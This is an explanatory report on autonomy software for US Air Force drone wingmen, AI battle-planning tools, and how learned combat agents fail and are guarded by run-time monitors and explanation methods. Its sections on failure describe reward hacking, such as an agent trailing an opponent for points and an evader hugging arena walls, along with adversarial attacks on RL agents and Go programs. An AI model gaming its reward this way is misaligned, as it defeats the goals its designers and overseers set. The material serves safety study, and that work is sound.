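The U.S. Air Force is buying the software separately from the aircraft. Its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* lists six companies that may supply it: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI received money for a first six-month contest, due to end in mid-December 2026. The Air Force will then keep one or two for another six months and choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It can still buy licences from any of the six, and will pay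 the full fee only if the software meets its users' needs.

All six have to follow a common government design so that their software can run on different aircraft. This makes poor software easier to replace, but two FQ-44s that look identical could fight differently, so a pilot's experience with one supplier's software may be a poor guide to another's.

In February 2026, a YFQ-42A used Collins's Sidekick software to carry out commands from a ground operator for more than four hours, according to Military Times (2026). Another YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff in April, and that model's test flights stopped for about six weeks until a software fix was ready. That summer, crewed fighters flew beside both types of CCA without controlling them.

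Then, in early October, an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A from the cockpit through simulated combat tasks, as D'Urso reported in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (2026). The F-22 will be the first fighter to work with CCAs, and the Air Force is considering the F-16, F-35A, F-15E and F-15EX for later.

The next step was to fly more than one CCA together. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported in November that Shield AI's Hivemind software had flown CCAs in formation and carried out tactics for fighting beyond visual range. These flights are closer to the team combat that researchers simulate, but flying a tactic in a test is easier than beating an opponent who is trying to disrupt it.

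### Does CCA software contain learned policies?

The Air Force did not say in its contract announcement whether any of the six companies' software contains a policy trained by reinforcement learning. It called the product "mission autonomy software", a term that covers scripts, search methods and trained networks. This is also unclear from the descriptions of the October test.

At least two of the suppliers have relevant experience, Lockheed Martin from PHANG-MAN and Shield AI from the ACE flights. They could reuse that work in a CCA, decide that a production aircraft needs software that is easier to check, or use a learned policy for a few manoeuvres and scripts for the rest. It is therefore safest to treat CCAs as autonomous aircraft whose use of RL is unconfirmed.

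### How the pilot gives an order

The F-22 pilots in the tests with General Atomics' MQ-20 used a touchscreen tablet to control the drone. The first flight took place over a Nevada range on 21 October 2025, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* reports that the tablet worked with a computing module called GRACE, which makes it easier to add new software to the F-22.

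The orders in the February 2026 MQ-20 test left different amounts of work to the aircraft's software. With a waypoint, the pilot chooses the destination and the software only has to fly there. With a patrol order, the software also has to decide when to turn and how to stay in its area. An order to engage a threat leaves most of the tactics to the software, though a person can still decide whether to fire.

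The largest orders resemble the set plays of a sports team. Before takeoff, the pilots and engineers could agree that "bracket left" means one aircraft approaches from each side, the left one switches on its radar, and both turn back if they lose their datalink. A single tap then replaces a dozen separate instructions. The pilot can also judge the aircraft's behaviour against the play, and a turn away from the target is easier to understand if it belongs to a known play. But a play covers only the situations its designers thought of. A learned policy might fill in the manoeuvres more flexibly, but this would make them harder to predict.

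Voice commands would let pilots keep their eyes outside and their hands on the controls, but a pilot straining against five times the force of gravity does not speak normally, and the radio is already busy. A tablet works silently, but the pilot has to glance at it and use a hand. Trevithick notes much debate about which interface to use, with tablets receiving most of the attention so far.

### How many drones can one pilot manage?

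Proposed ratios range from three to eight CCAs per fighter, and the Air Force has not made clear which it expects to use. Tests have used fewer drones per fighter. The F-22 pilot directed one YFQ-44A in October, and each crewed fighter in the Valkyrie training event controlled two drones.

In December 2026, Lt. Gen. Cropsey warned that the Air Force could "risk drowning people in the data" once everything was connected. He said it would gather data from a huge number of sensors and pass some of it to the person making "lethal decisions". He wanted a solution like the mobile phone, which is extremely complex inside but simple to use. That describes the aim well, but a phone can safely hide its workings because its errors are rarely fatal.

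A simple calculation shows how hard the higher ratios would be. Suppose that each drone needs the pilot's attention for $t_a$ seconds at a time, and can then be left alone for $t_n$ seconds. One full cycle takes $t_a + t_n$ seconds. If the pilot can give the drones a fraction $f$ of his or her time, the largest number of drones is

$$n = f \times \frac{t_a + t_n}{t_a},$$

rounded down. The values below are invented, but they show which quantities matter. In each case the pilot spends a third of the time on the drones and the rest on flying, sensors and the radio.

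| Situation | Attention per drone | Time left alone | Number of drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet patrol | 10 s | 110 s | 4 |
| Combat, with detailed orders | 10 s | 20 s | 1 |
| Combat, with one-tap plays | 2 s | 20 s | 3 |
| Combat, with one-tap plays and 3 s to check the situation | 5 s | 20 s | 1 |

A pilot who can comfortably manage four drones on patrol may manage only one when the fighting starts. Plays called with one tap help a great deal, but most of the gain disappears if the pilot first has to work out from the display what each drone is doing.

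To manage eight drones with detailed orders that take ten seconds each, the pilot would have to leave each drone alone for 230 seconds at a time. With two-second orders this falls to 46 seconds, but the two sides in the earlier engagement close by 28 km in that time. Eight drones per fighter is plausible only if the drones can handle a large part of a fight by themselves.

The estimate is also generous because it assumes that the drones need attention one after another, while in combat they are likely to need it at the same time. If three drones detect incoming missiles at once and each order takes ten seconds, the third drone gets its order after 30 seconds, which is longer than the 28 seconds the missile in *BVR Sim* took to cover 30 km.

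The time a pilot spends reading explanations counts in the same calculation. If a pilot using one-tap plays reads a three-second explanation each time, the attention per drone rises from two seconds to five. To manage as many drones as before, the pilot has to be able to leave each one alone for 50 seconds instead of 20. An explanation that only describes what the drone is doing makes the overload worse, but one can be worth the time if it gives the pilot good reason to look away for longer or prevents a serious mistake.

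The Air Force could also share the work among more people. A two-seat fighter has a second crew member who could direct the drones, and a ground operator could take over during a quiet patrol. The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want to be able to pass control of drones to one another during a mission. Each handover adds work, though, because the person taking over has to learn what the drones are doing and what orders they already have.

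### Software for the battle staff

Above the pilots, battle managers direct many aircraft at once and staff plan the missions. A series of US Air Force experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) has tested software that helps with this work. Crews faced problems such as attacking a target, refuelling aircraft, or finding somewhere to land when a base had been damaged. The software proposed *courses of action* (sequences of steps for solving a problem), and people chose among them.

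Breaking Defense reported that in the first event, in summer 2025, software helped crews deal with twice as many problems and produce three times as many valid solutions. The Air Force said that the software made about as many errors as people did.

#### Faster plans, more to check

The second event focused on choosing the best weapon system for a target. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley describes how six companies and one military team watched crews work without help, built tools for them in two weeks, and then compared the crews' performance with and without the tools. The software responded in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone.

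Maj. Gen. Robert Claude said that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The software was about 400 times faster per plan. But not all of its plans would have worked, and the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* described some of the options as nonsensical.

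These reports are compatible with the Air Force's claim that the software was about as accurate as people. If both are right 70% of the time, about one of three human plans would be bad, compared with 90 of 300 machine plans. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds checking each solution would need 50 minutes for a single problem, longer than it took people to write three plans.

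In practice, the software would have to rank the options and show only a few. The commander could choose only from those, so the ranking would itself be an important decision.

#### A 97% success rate

Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that at the third event, in September 2025, the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for people. The people took about 19 minutes, while the software took less than one.

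Several features of the test favoured the software. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) explains that the organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant had two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, but only the people forgot parts of them. The company with the best tool had also reorganised the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The one-minute figure presumably excludes this human work.

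The test also compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew, on problems like those the crews train for. Still, tired people often face unfamiliar problems in war, and a gap of 49 percentage points is too large to dismiss. The result is good evidence that software can help a staff with problems beyond its experience, but weaker evidence that it can help an experienced staff doing its usual work.

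Col. John Ohlund, who led the project, said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

#### Joining the steps together

In May 2026 the Air Force combined tools from the first three events in a two-week experiment called MASH. One tool recommended what a force could do about a target, the next ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and a third added the support the attack would need. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a battle manager whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier. With the software, the team could finish five or six in the same time. Some of that improvement may have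 come from the crew's week of practice and from changes the developers made to the tools at its request.

Errors can also pass from one tool to the next. If each of the three steps is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. A person who checks only the final plan may not notice that the first step misjudged the target.

The people using the software did not always have the authority to carry out its proposals. Ohlund pointed out that Air Force battle managers cannot order an attack in space or cyberspace, so they prepare options for a commander who can. The software was meant to do more of that preparation, while the commander would still make the decision.

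Henley does not mention reinforcement learning in the accounts of these experiments. Ohlund warned that language models might misunderstand military jargon, which suggests that some of the tools used such models. Other tools may not have needed machine learning. There are 3,628,800 ways to match ten weapons with ten targets one to one, but if planners can score each pairing, standard optimisation methods find the matching with the best total score almost instantly.

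### Learned agents in wargames

Researchers have used reinforcement learning for higher-level decisions in wargames, where software can play thousands of battles without risk. Black (2024), in *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, trained agents for a general combat simulation on a gameboard. The simulation did not model an air campaign, but it raised the same problem of dividing decisions between levels.

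Black first gave each agent a summary of its surroundings in which distant things counted for less, and this worked better than giving it the whole board. He then improved performance with a hybrid in which a learned manager set objectives and scripted units carried them out.

Black's approach reverses the arrangement in current flight tests, where people make the high-level decisions and a learned agent handles the manoeuvres. It makes sense in a wargame because moving a unit across a board is easy to script and deciding where to send it is not, whereas in a dogfight the movement itself is the hard part.

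He also tried learned policies at every level, with a commander directing managers who directed the units. The first tests showed no improvement. This may be because a learned manager's orders are useful only to the extent that the units can follow them, so weaknesses at each level add up. Lockheed Martin's team had a simpler problem to solve with PHANG-MAN, which had only two levels and one aircraft.

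Planning a real air campaign would be harder still, partly because the reward is difficult to define. In a dogfight, destroying the opponent and surviving cover most of what matters. In a campaign, the designers would have to decide in advance how many aircraft to risk for a bridge, whether to protect a base or a city first, and how much to value a missile that might be needed next week. A commander can settle such questions as they arise and change the answers when the political situation changes, whereas a trained agent keeps the values in its reward until someone retrains it.

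## How can a learned agent fail, and what limits the damage?

An agent trained on a flawed reward will learn the flaws too. Suppose designers give it 1 point for every second it spends close behind an opponent and 10 points for shooting the opponent down, which ends the fight. An agent that shoots the opponent down after five seconds collects 15 points, while one that trails the opponent for a minute without firing collects 60. With a discount factor close to 1, training will favour trailing, and the agent's rising score will look like progress.

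### Rewards that pay for the wrong behaviour

This is *reward hacking*, in which an agent collects reward in a way its designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes two overlapping causes, a wrong reward, as above, and a gap in the training environment that the agent can exploit. Engineers fix a wrong reward by rewriting it and a gap by repairing the simulator. PHANG-MAN's tendency to break off attacks early may have come from the tenfold health in its practice fights. If so, rewriting the reward might not have fixed it.

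*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* addresses the trailing problem in a small interceptor drone with an interception bonus that shrinks every second, which discourages loitering near the target. Training still produced other side effects. Early policies moved the elevator back and forth up to its limits. With a stricter penalty on the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, the policy did the same with the rudder, and the aircraft swung from side to side in real flight.

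An opponent can exploit a reward too. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz, 2026) trained two simulated quadcopters against each other, one carrying a net and the other trying to escape. The pursuer gained 10 points for a catch and lost 30 for crashing or leaving the arena, so an attack near a wall was worth making only if the risk of overshooting was below about one in four. The evader quickly learned to stay safe by flying close to the walls, and the researchers had to add a penalty zone there for the evader alone. The hard deck in a dogfight is a similar boundary.

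Better training does not necessarily fix the problems caused by a flawed reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four environments with flawed rewards and varied the agents' capability, for example by using larger networks or longer training. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the real goal, and in some cases their behaviour changed suddenly when capability reached a threshold. If a supplier trains an air combat agent for longer, the agent's score could rise while its behaviour gets worse.

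### Conditions outside the training

Engineers vary the simulated physics in training, but only in ways they anticipate. In early flights of the interceptor, the onboard software sent the policy new data 10 to 20 times a second, but the policy had trained on 40 to 50 updates a second. The team calls matching the two rates one of its key insights.

The interceptor's learned policy had also trained mainly on chases from behind. In simulated tests it caught 83% of its targets in a tail chase, but 47% when it approached at 45 degrees and 58% head-on. Some of that drop comes from the geometry, because pure pursuit, a simple rule that always steers straight at the target, also fell, to 29% at 45 degrees and 34% head-on. *Proportional navigation*, a classic missile-guidance rule that turns in proportion to how fast the direction to the target changes, lost the least and beat the learned policy at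 45 degrees. The learned policy had beaten it in most other tests, so unfamiliarity with these approaches probably explains part of the policy's drop.

In two of eight flights against a moving virtual target, the aircraft steered away from the target and the team aborted the attempt. The likely cause is that, at long range, the filter that estimates the target's position sometimes produced distances far beyond any in the training. The policy also cut its throttle, as it did in simulation after losing a target for a while. A throttle cut like this could help a pilot tell such an error from a flanking move.

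### Sensors that mislead

In one of the interceptor's six engagements with a real drone, the detector locked on to a bird or another aircraft. The human operators also took it for the target and switched the policy on. Six seconds into the attack, the camera had detected nothing for 3.7 seconds, yet the aircraft was still flying normally towards an estimated position. The researchers count this persistence as a strength because it lets the aircraft find its target again after a gap in detections, but here it kept the aircraft chasing a false target.

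Old information can do as much harm as false information. Search simulated a mission in which an aircraft planned its route around enemy missiles using an outdated list of their positions. The aircraft's sensor missed a missile site that had moved, and the aircraft flew into the site's range. A conventional search algorithm chose the route, so this danger isn't limited to RL.

An enemy can also feed an agent false data. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) simulated fake satellite-navigation signals that made obstacles seem farther away than they were. The attack mostly caused detours rather than failed missions, so a test that counted only completed missions would have missed much of its effect. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024), Dabholkar made small, hard-to-notice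 changes to the battlefield data reaching a learned commander in a simulated battle. The commander performed worse, but an attacker would need access to the data on its way to the agent.

In *ARMOR*, Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that existing methods for safe RL do not work against physical attacks such as fake GPS signals. Their agent estimates the drone's true state from a history of sensor readings. It learns to do this during training from a second network that receives information about the attack. The approach depends on having enough good data in the history to reveal the false readings, which heavy jamming might prevent.

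### Opponents that behave strangely

Overfitting to fixed opponents is common in drone pursuit too, as *AgilePE* (2026) notes, and training against a learning opponent can produce the same weakness. Gavin and colleagues tested their learned pursuer and two simple guidance rules in an arena 40 metres across, with 10,000 chases of up to ten seconds for each pairing. These are the shares of chases that ended in a catch:

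| Pursuer | Hovering target | Scripted evader | Learned evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 20.7% | 34.0% | 66.5% |
| Pure pursuit | 100% | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Improved proportional navigation | 97.5% | 68.8% | 49.2% |

The learned policy was the best pursuer of the evader it had trained with, but it failed to catch four in five hovering targets. Gavin and colleagues suggest that it had rarely encountered a stationary target because the evader in training was always fleeing. It also received only current data, so it could not distinguish a hovering target from one about to dart away. In a smaller arena, where the walls had probably forced the evader to slow down during training, a separately trained pursuer caught 91% of hovering targets.

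A pool of varied opponents, like PHANG-MAN's, should reduce this problem, but research on the board game Go suggests that it won't eliminate the problem. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. These opponents didn't play Go well, but they won more than 97% of their games by leading KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts could learn to do the same. The attack also worked against other top programs without further training.

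Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to its training. The improved program never lost to the original attacker, but after some further training the attacker won about nine games in ten. The second defence, nine rounds of alternating attack and defence training, produced a program that beat nearly all the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender, still won 81% of games at one setting. The third defence, a different type of neural network, was vulnerable too.

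These attackers could run KataGo's network as often as they liked. An enemy air force would have a harder job, because it would need a captured aircraft, stolen software or a good imitation to practise on. In other respects, a Go program is easier to defend than a combat agent, because the rules are fixed, each turn offers a limited set of moves, and both players see the whole board. If the strongest Go programs have such weaknesses, air forces should expect to find them in combat agents.

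### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an agent completes $n$ test flights without a failure. If its true chance of failing on any flight is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Flights without a failure | Failure rate the record still allows |
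|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Twenty clean flights are therefore compatible with a failure rate of one flight in seven. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 flights without a failure, or twelve years at one flight every working day. One failure raises the number needed to about 4,700.

A simulator can run 3,000 fights quickly, but the result only bounds failures in the simulator. A tiny rounding difference between two processors changed who won some of PHANG-MAN's fights, and a simulator differs from a real aircraft by much more than that.

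The formula also assumes that future flights will resemble the tests, but an enemy looks for situations that don't. An agent that fails in one situation out of 10,000 has a 74% chance of passing all of 3,000 random tests. An opponent who finds that situation and can bring it about will beat the agent every time. KataGo's superb record against ordinary players did not reveal that it could have a 97% loss rate.

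### Run-time assurance

Because neither training nor testing can rule out a bad decision, engineers add protection that works even when the agent is wrong. *Run-time assurance* surrounds the agent with simpler software that people can check:

| Part | What it does | Example near the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | Flies the mission | Dives after an opponent |
| Monitor | Checks whether a safe way out remains | Calculates the height needed to pull out |
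| Backup controller | Flies a simple recovery manoeuvre | Levels the wings and pulls up |
| Switching rule | Decides whose commands reach the aircraft | Changes over while there is still enough height |

Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, explain that proving a complicated autopilot safe can cost too much, so engineers verify the recovery controller and leave the autopilot unproven. A recovery usually disrupts the mission, so the monitor must step in early enough to save the aircraft but not so early that it ruins the attack.

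Some crewed fighters already have a system of this kind, automatic ground-collision avoidance, which predicts an impact, levels the wings and pulls up. Flying into the ground is the leading cause of death in F-16s, often after a hard turn has left the pilot unconscious or disoriented. Researchers have also used the system to study pilots' trust.

#### Pulling out of a dive

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, and its backup controller can pull up with a net acceleration of 4 g (four times the acceleration of gravity, after subtracting gravity's own pull). The aircraft then follows a circular arc with a radius of

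$$R = \frac{v^2}{a} = \frac{200^2}{4 \times 9.81} \approx 1{,}020 \text{ m},$$

and by the time it is level it has lost

$$R\,(1 - \cos 30^\circ) \approx 1{,}020 \times 0.134 \approx 140 \text{ m}.$$

That figure excludes any delay. The aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second, so it loses another 50 metres if detecting the problem and starting the pull takes half a second. It loses more if it first has to roll upright.

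| Dive angle at 200 m/s | Height lost in the pull-out | Extra height for each second of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 35 m | 52 m |
| 30° | 137 m | 100 m |
| 45° | 299 m | 141 m |
| 60° | 510 m | 173 m |

A fixed warning height would be a poor rule. One that is high enough for a 60-degree dive would interrupt many harmless shallow ones. The monitor should instead calculate the margin $h$, the height that would be left above the floor if the aircraft started its recovery now:

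$$h = H - H_{\min} - \frac{v^2}{a}(1 - \cos\theta)$$

$H$ is the altitude, $H_{\min}$ the floor and $\theta$ the dive angle. The *safe set* contains every state in which $h$ is zero or more. An aircraft can be above the floor but already outside this set. For example, with a floor of 1,000 metres, an aircraft at 1,100 metres in the 30-degree dive has 100 metres left but needs 137.

#### The barrier condition

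The simplest switching rule changes to the backup controller when $h$ reaches a small reserve. A *control barrier function* allows a smoother rule, which limits how fast the margin may shrink:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\kappa h$$

The designers choose a positive number $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0.5$ per second, the margin may shrink at up to 100 metres per second when it is 200 metres, at up to 25 when it is 50, and not at all when it is zero. An aircraft that starts inside the safe set and always meets this condition therefore stays inside the set. The aircraft in the example can always meet the condition, because a full 4 g pull keeps $h$ constant.

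In the steady 30-degree dive, $h$ falls by 100 metres per second, so the monitor starts to ease the aircraft out when $h$ is 200 metres, at an altitude of 1,337 metres. If the monitor instead switched at the last moment, allowing half a second for delay, the agent would stay in control down to about 1,190 metres. The barrier rule therefore intervenes about 150 metres higher, but more gently. A larger $\kappa$ would start the intervention later and make it more abrupt.

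The X-62A flights in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* used a related method. The Guardrails software repeatedly simulated the backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and took the smallest margin it found along the way. It then mixed the two commands:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

$\lambda$ rises from close to 0 far from the limit, where the pilot has control, to 1 at the limit, where the backup has control. With an illustrative $\beta$ of 0.01 per metre, a margin of 100 metres gives a $\lambda$ of 0.37. If the pilot commands 1 g and the backup commands 5 g at that margin, the aircraft pulls about 2.5 g.

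The altitude and boundary limits held, but the aircraft exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the software limited the commanded g and the aircraft slightly overshot it. When the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control passed back and forth. The software also intervened relatively far above the minimum altitude.

Unlike a flight record, a mathematical guarantee covers states that nobody has tested, but it applies only to the aircraft as the equations model it. Guardrails treats the F-16 as a single point and ignores wind and changes in airspeed, although the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. The researchers argue that similar simplified models have worked on other robots, which is reassuring, but a combat aircraft with a damaged wing would need a new model.

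### Monitors and learned agents

Guardrails could process an agent's commands just as they do a human pilot's, since the formula does not depend on the commands' source. But the agent might not cope as well as the pilot did. For example, the interceptor's policy takes its own previous command as an input. If a monitor changed that command before it reached the controls, the policy would receive a combination of command and response that might never have occurred in training.

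Tests that combine run-time assurance with RL have mostly used systems simpler than fighters. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) used drones to stand in for spacecraft. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) used a simulated pendulum and simulated spacecraft docking. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a flight test of a collision-avoidance neural network under run-time assurance. That test is closer to air combat, but the network may not have been trained by RL. The nearest equivalent in fighters is the 2026 X-62A project that tested operators' limits on an outside developer's agent. These tests show that the combination can work, but not how often a monitor would have to overrule an agent in a dogfight.

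Training with the monitor on and training with it off both have drawbacks. If the monitor is on and prevents every crash, the agent never receives a crash penalty and may learn to dive at the ground and rely on the backup to pull it out, which would be dangerous if the monitor ever failed. If the monitor is off, the agent will first encounter its interventions in flight. A compromise is to train with the monitor on and penalize the agent each time the monitor intervenes, although too large a penalty would make the agent overly cautious.

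Designers can also use RL in the safety system. Lazarus and colleagues used it to train the monitor to decide when to switch. *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) came out of AI concept projects for Hürjet, a Turkish jet trainer. A learned recovery might lose less altitude than a fixed one, but it replaces a simple part that the design relied on with one that is hard to check.

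### What a monitor cannot guard

A monitor depends on accurate measurements. If false signals make the altitude read 200 metres too high, the monitor calculates a margin that is 200 metres too large and starts the recovery too late. An altimeter that doesn't share the agent's sensors would help, as would a larger reserve.

Guaranteeing several limits at once is harder than guaranteeing one. Engineers can combine them by using the smallest margin, but the backup manoeuvre must then respect every limit. For a mixed team, the most important limit to add is collision avoidance between aircraft. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) proposed a monitor that avoids collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area. The Guardrails researchers list collision avoidance as future work. In combat, a manoeuvre that avoids the ground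 or a wingman may turn the aircraft into the path of a missile. An enemy who knows the limits could try to force a choice between these dangers, much as the evader used the arena walls.

Target choice is a different problem because no instrument measures whether a target is the right one. A monitor can enforce a rule such as "fire only at contacts identified as hostile", but it depends on the identification being correct. Suppose 20 of 1,000 contacts are hostile and the identification is right 99% of the time for both hostile and non-hostile contacts. The rule would then allow the agent to attack about 30 contacts, about 10 of which are not hostile. The monitor could also block every launch until the pilot approves it, but the pilot may be looking at the same wrong label.

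## What can be explained about a learned agent's decisions?

A run-time monitor can pull an aircraft out of a dive without any information about why the agent dived. But if a pilot's uncrewed aircraft turns away from an opponent, the monitor cannot help the pilot tell whether the turn is a flanking move or a mistake, because both can stay well clear of the ground. The pilot needs information about the agent's decision.

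The methods that supply it belong to a field called *explainable reinforcement learning*. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and found no agreed way to sort them. The survey separates methods that explain a single action, a sequence of actions or a whole policy. For someone who wants to know about one turn, it is easier to start from the question:

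| Question | Method | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which reward made turning away look better than attacking? | Reward decomposition | Better position, at a higher risk |
| Which observations mattered? | Feature attribution | Mostly the distance to the missile |
| What would have changed the choice? | Counterfactual | A missile 5 km farther away |
| What does the agent do in general? | Decision tree, map or summary | It turns away from any missile within 20 km |

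All four answers could be true of the same turn.

### Which reward favoured the action?

The reward for an air combat agent is often a sum of named terms, as PHANG-MAN's was. An ordinary critic estimates only the total. In *reward decomposition*, it estimates each term separately. If the reward at every step is $r = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n$, then the expected return splits in the same way:

$$Q(s,a) = Q_1(s,a) + Q_2(s,a) + \dots + Q_n(s,a)$$

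Each part is an ordinary action-value that counts only one of the rewards.

Suppose an opponent is behind the agent and off to one side. The agent can turn hard towards the opponent, or extend away, which means flying straight out at full speed to gain distance. These are invented values for the two actions:

| Action | Safety | Position | Shot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn hard | −2.0 | +3.0 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
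| Extend away | −0.5 | +1.0 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| Difference | −1.5 | +2.0 | +1.3 | +1.8 |

The agent turns hard because its estimated total for turning, 2.5, is higher than its total for extending, 0.7. Turning is more dangerous, but the gain in position alone outweighs the danger, so a pilot's display could leave out the shot term and show only "better position, more risk". An engineer who thinks the agent is too bold can also work out how much more weight safety would need to reverse the choice. The other two terms favour turning by 3.3 and safety favours extending by 1.5, so the safety weight would have to be more than 2.2 times as large. This is a rough guide, because retraining with the new weight would change all the estimates.

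The explanation depends on which alternative the engineer picks. Suppose the agent could also climb, with values of −1.0 for safety, +3.0 for position and 0 for a shot, a total of +2.0. Position is the largest part of the hard turn's value, but it is the same for the climb, so the agent prefers turning to climbing because of the shot. A display that showed only the largest part of the chosen action's value would give the wrong reason for that preference.

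#### Training the parts together

The separate estimates have to describe the same future flight. In Q-learning, each part therefore learns from the next action that is best overall:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^*) - Q_c(s,a)\,], \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

Here $c$ stands for one of the rewards. Suppose that in the next state, breaking left is worth 5 for safety and 0 for position, and breaking right is worth 0 for safety and 4 for position. The best total the agent can get is 5, by breaking left. If each part instead learned from the action with the highest value for its own reward, safety would use a value of 5 and position a value of 4. These add up to 9, which is more than any single action can achieve.

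#### Where the method runs out

Reward decomposition requires a reward made of parts that people can understand. A reward based only on winning and losing has no such parts, and if there are a dozen small shaping terms, someone has to group them. The method also explains a choice only by the rewards the agent expected from it. A pilot could learn that the agent expected turning to be safer, but not whether the agent had detected a missile.

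Splitting value estimates into parts suits some agents better than others. A *deep Q-network* has no actor. It estimates the value of every available action and the agent takes the highest, so the parts add up to the numbers that decided the choice. In soft actor-critic, which trained PHANG-MAN, the actor makes the choice, so the critic's parts might add up to a higher value for extending away when the actor turns hard. MAPPO's critic doesn't estimate a value for each action, so engineers would have to train another network to make the comparison.

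### A map of one agent's tactics

In *Explainability of AI-driven air combat agent*, Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues (2023) grouped rewards by meaning and gave two examples of how experts and non-experts could use these groups to judge and debug an agent. They later applied the idea to every position in a simplified dogfight. Both aircraft flew in two dimensions, and the agent had nine actions, such as slowing down while turning right. It had three Q-networks, one each for pointing at the opponent (weighted 0.4), being behind it (0.4) and keeping a useful distance (0.2).

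The explanation of a single decision was less helpful than the researchers had hoped. With the opponent ahead and in range, the agent slowed down and turned right, mainly for the sake of pointing and position. But its estimates for the other actions were almost the same, including the estimate for speeding up and turning right, which the researchers expected to score lower because it would put the aircraft in front of its opponent. The parts of the estimates also jumped from one moment to the next, so nobody could have followed them during a fight.

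The researchers then averaged the parts over the regions pilots use to describe a dogfight: offensive, defensive, neutral and head-on. They also made a colour map in which red, green and blue stood for the three rewards. On one side of the map, pointing at the opponent had the largest share in every region except neutral, where being behind the opponent had the largest share. The researchers thought a person on the defensive would care more about getting behind the opponent than pointing at it.

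The map was most useful for showing that the agent's estimates were not symmetrical, although a dogfight that starts with the opponent on the left is the mirror image of one that starts with the opponent on the right. In one test flight, the agent turned towards a target flying straight ahead, sped up and closed in. In the mirror-image flight, it also turned towards the target but failed to close in. Twenty seconds into that flight, the distance estimate favoured speeding up, but the total favoured slowing down, mainly because of the estimate for being behind the target.

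This is the clearest case in air combat of an explanation method exposing a fault. The researchers already knew from earlier fights that their agents were stronger on one side than the other, but the decomposition showed which estimates conflicted, so an engineer would know where to look. However, the map shows only each reward's share of the chosen action's value, and the largest share need not have decided the choice, as the climb example shows. The researchers also compared the agent with human expectations they had supplied themselves, and no pilot appears to have used the map.

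### Which observations mattered?

*Feature attribution* gives each observation a score for its influence on a choice. The cheapest kind is *saliency*, which measures how much the network's output $y$ changes when an input $x_i$ changes very slightly:

$$\text{saliency}_i = \left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A single backward pass through the network gives the saliency scores for all inputs, which is fast enough to do for every decision in flight. But suppose an agent pulls the stick fully back whenever it is below 1,200 feet, and it is now at 1,050. Altitude is the only reason for the pull, yet its saliency is zero because the agent would pull just as hard at 1,051 feet.

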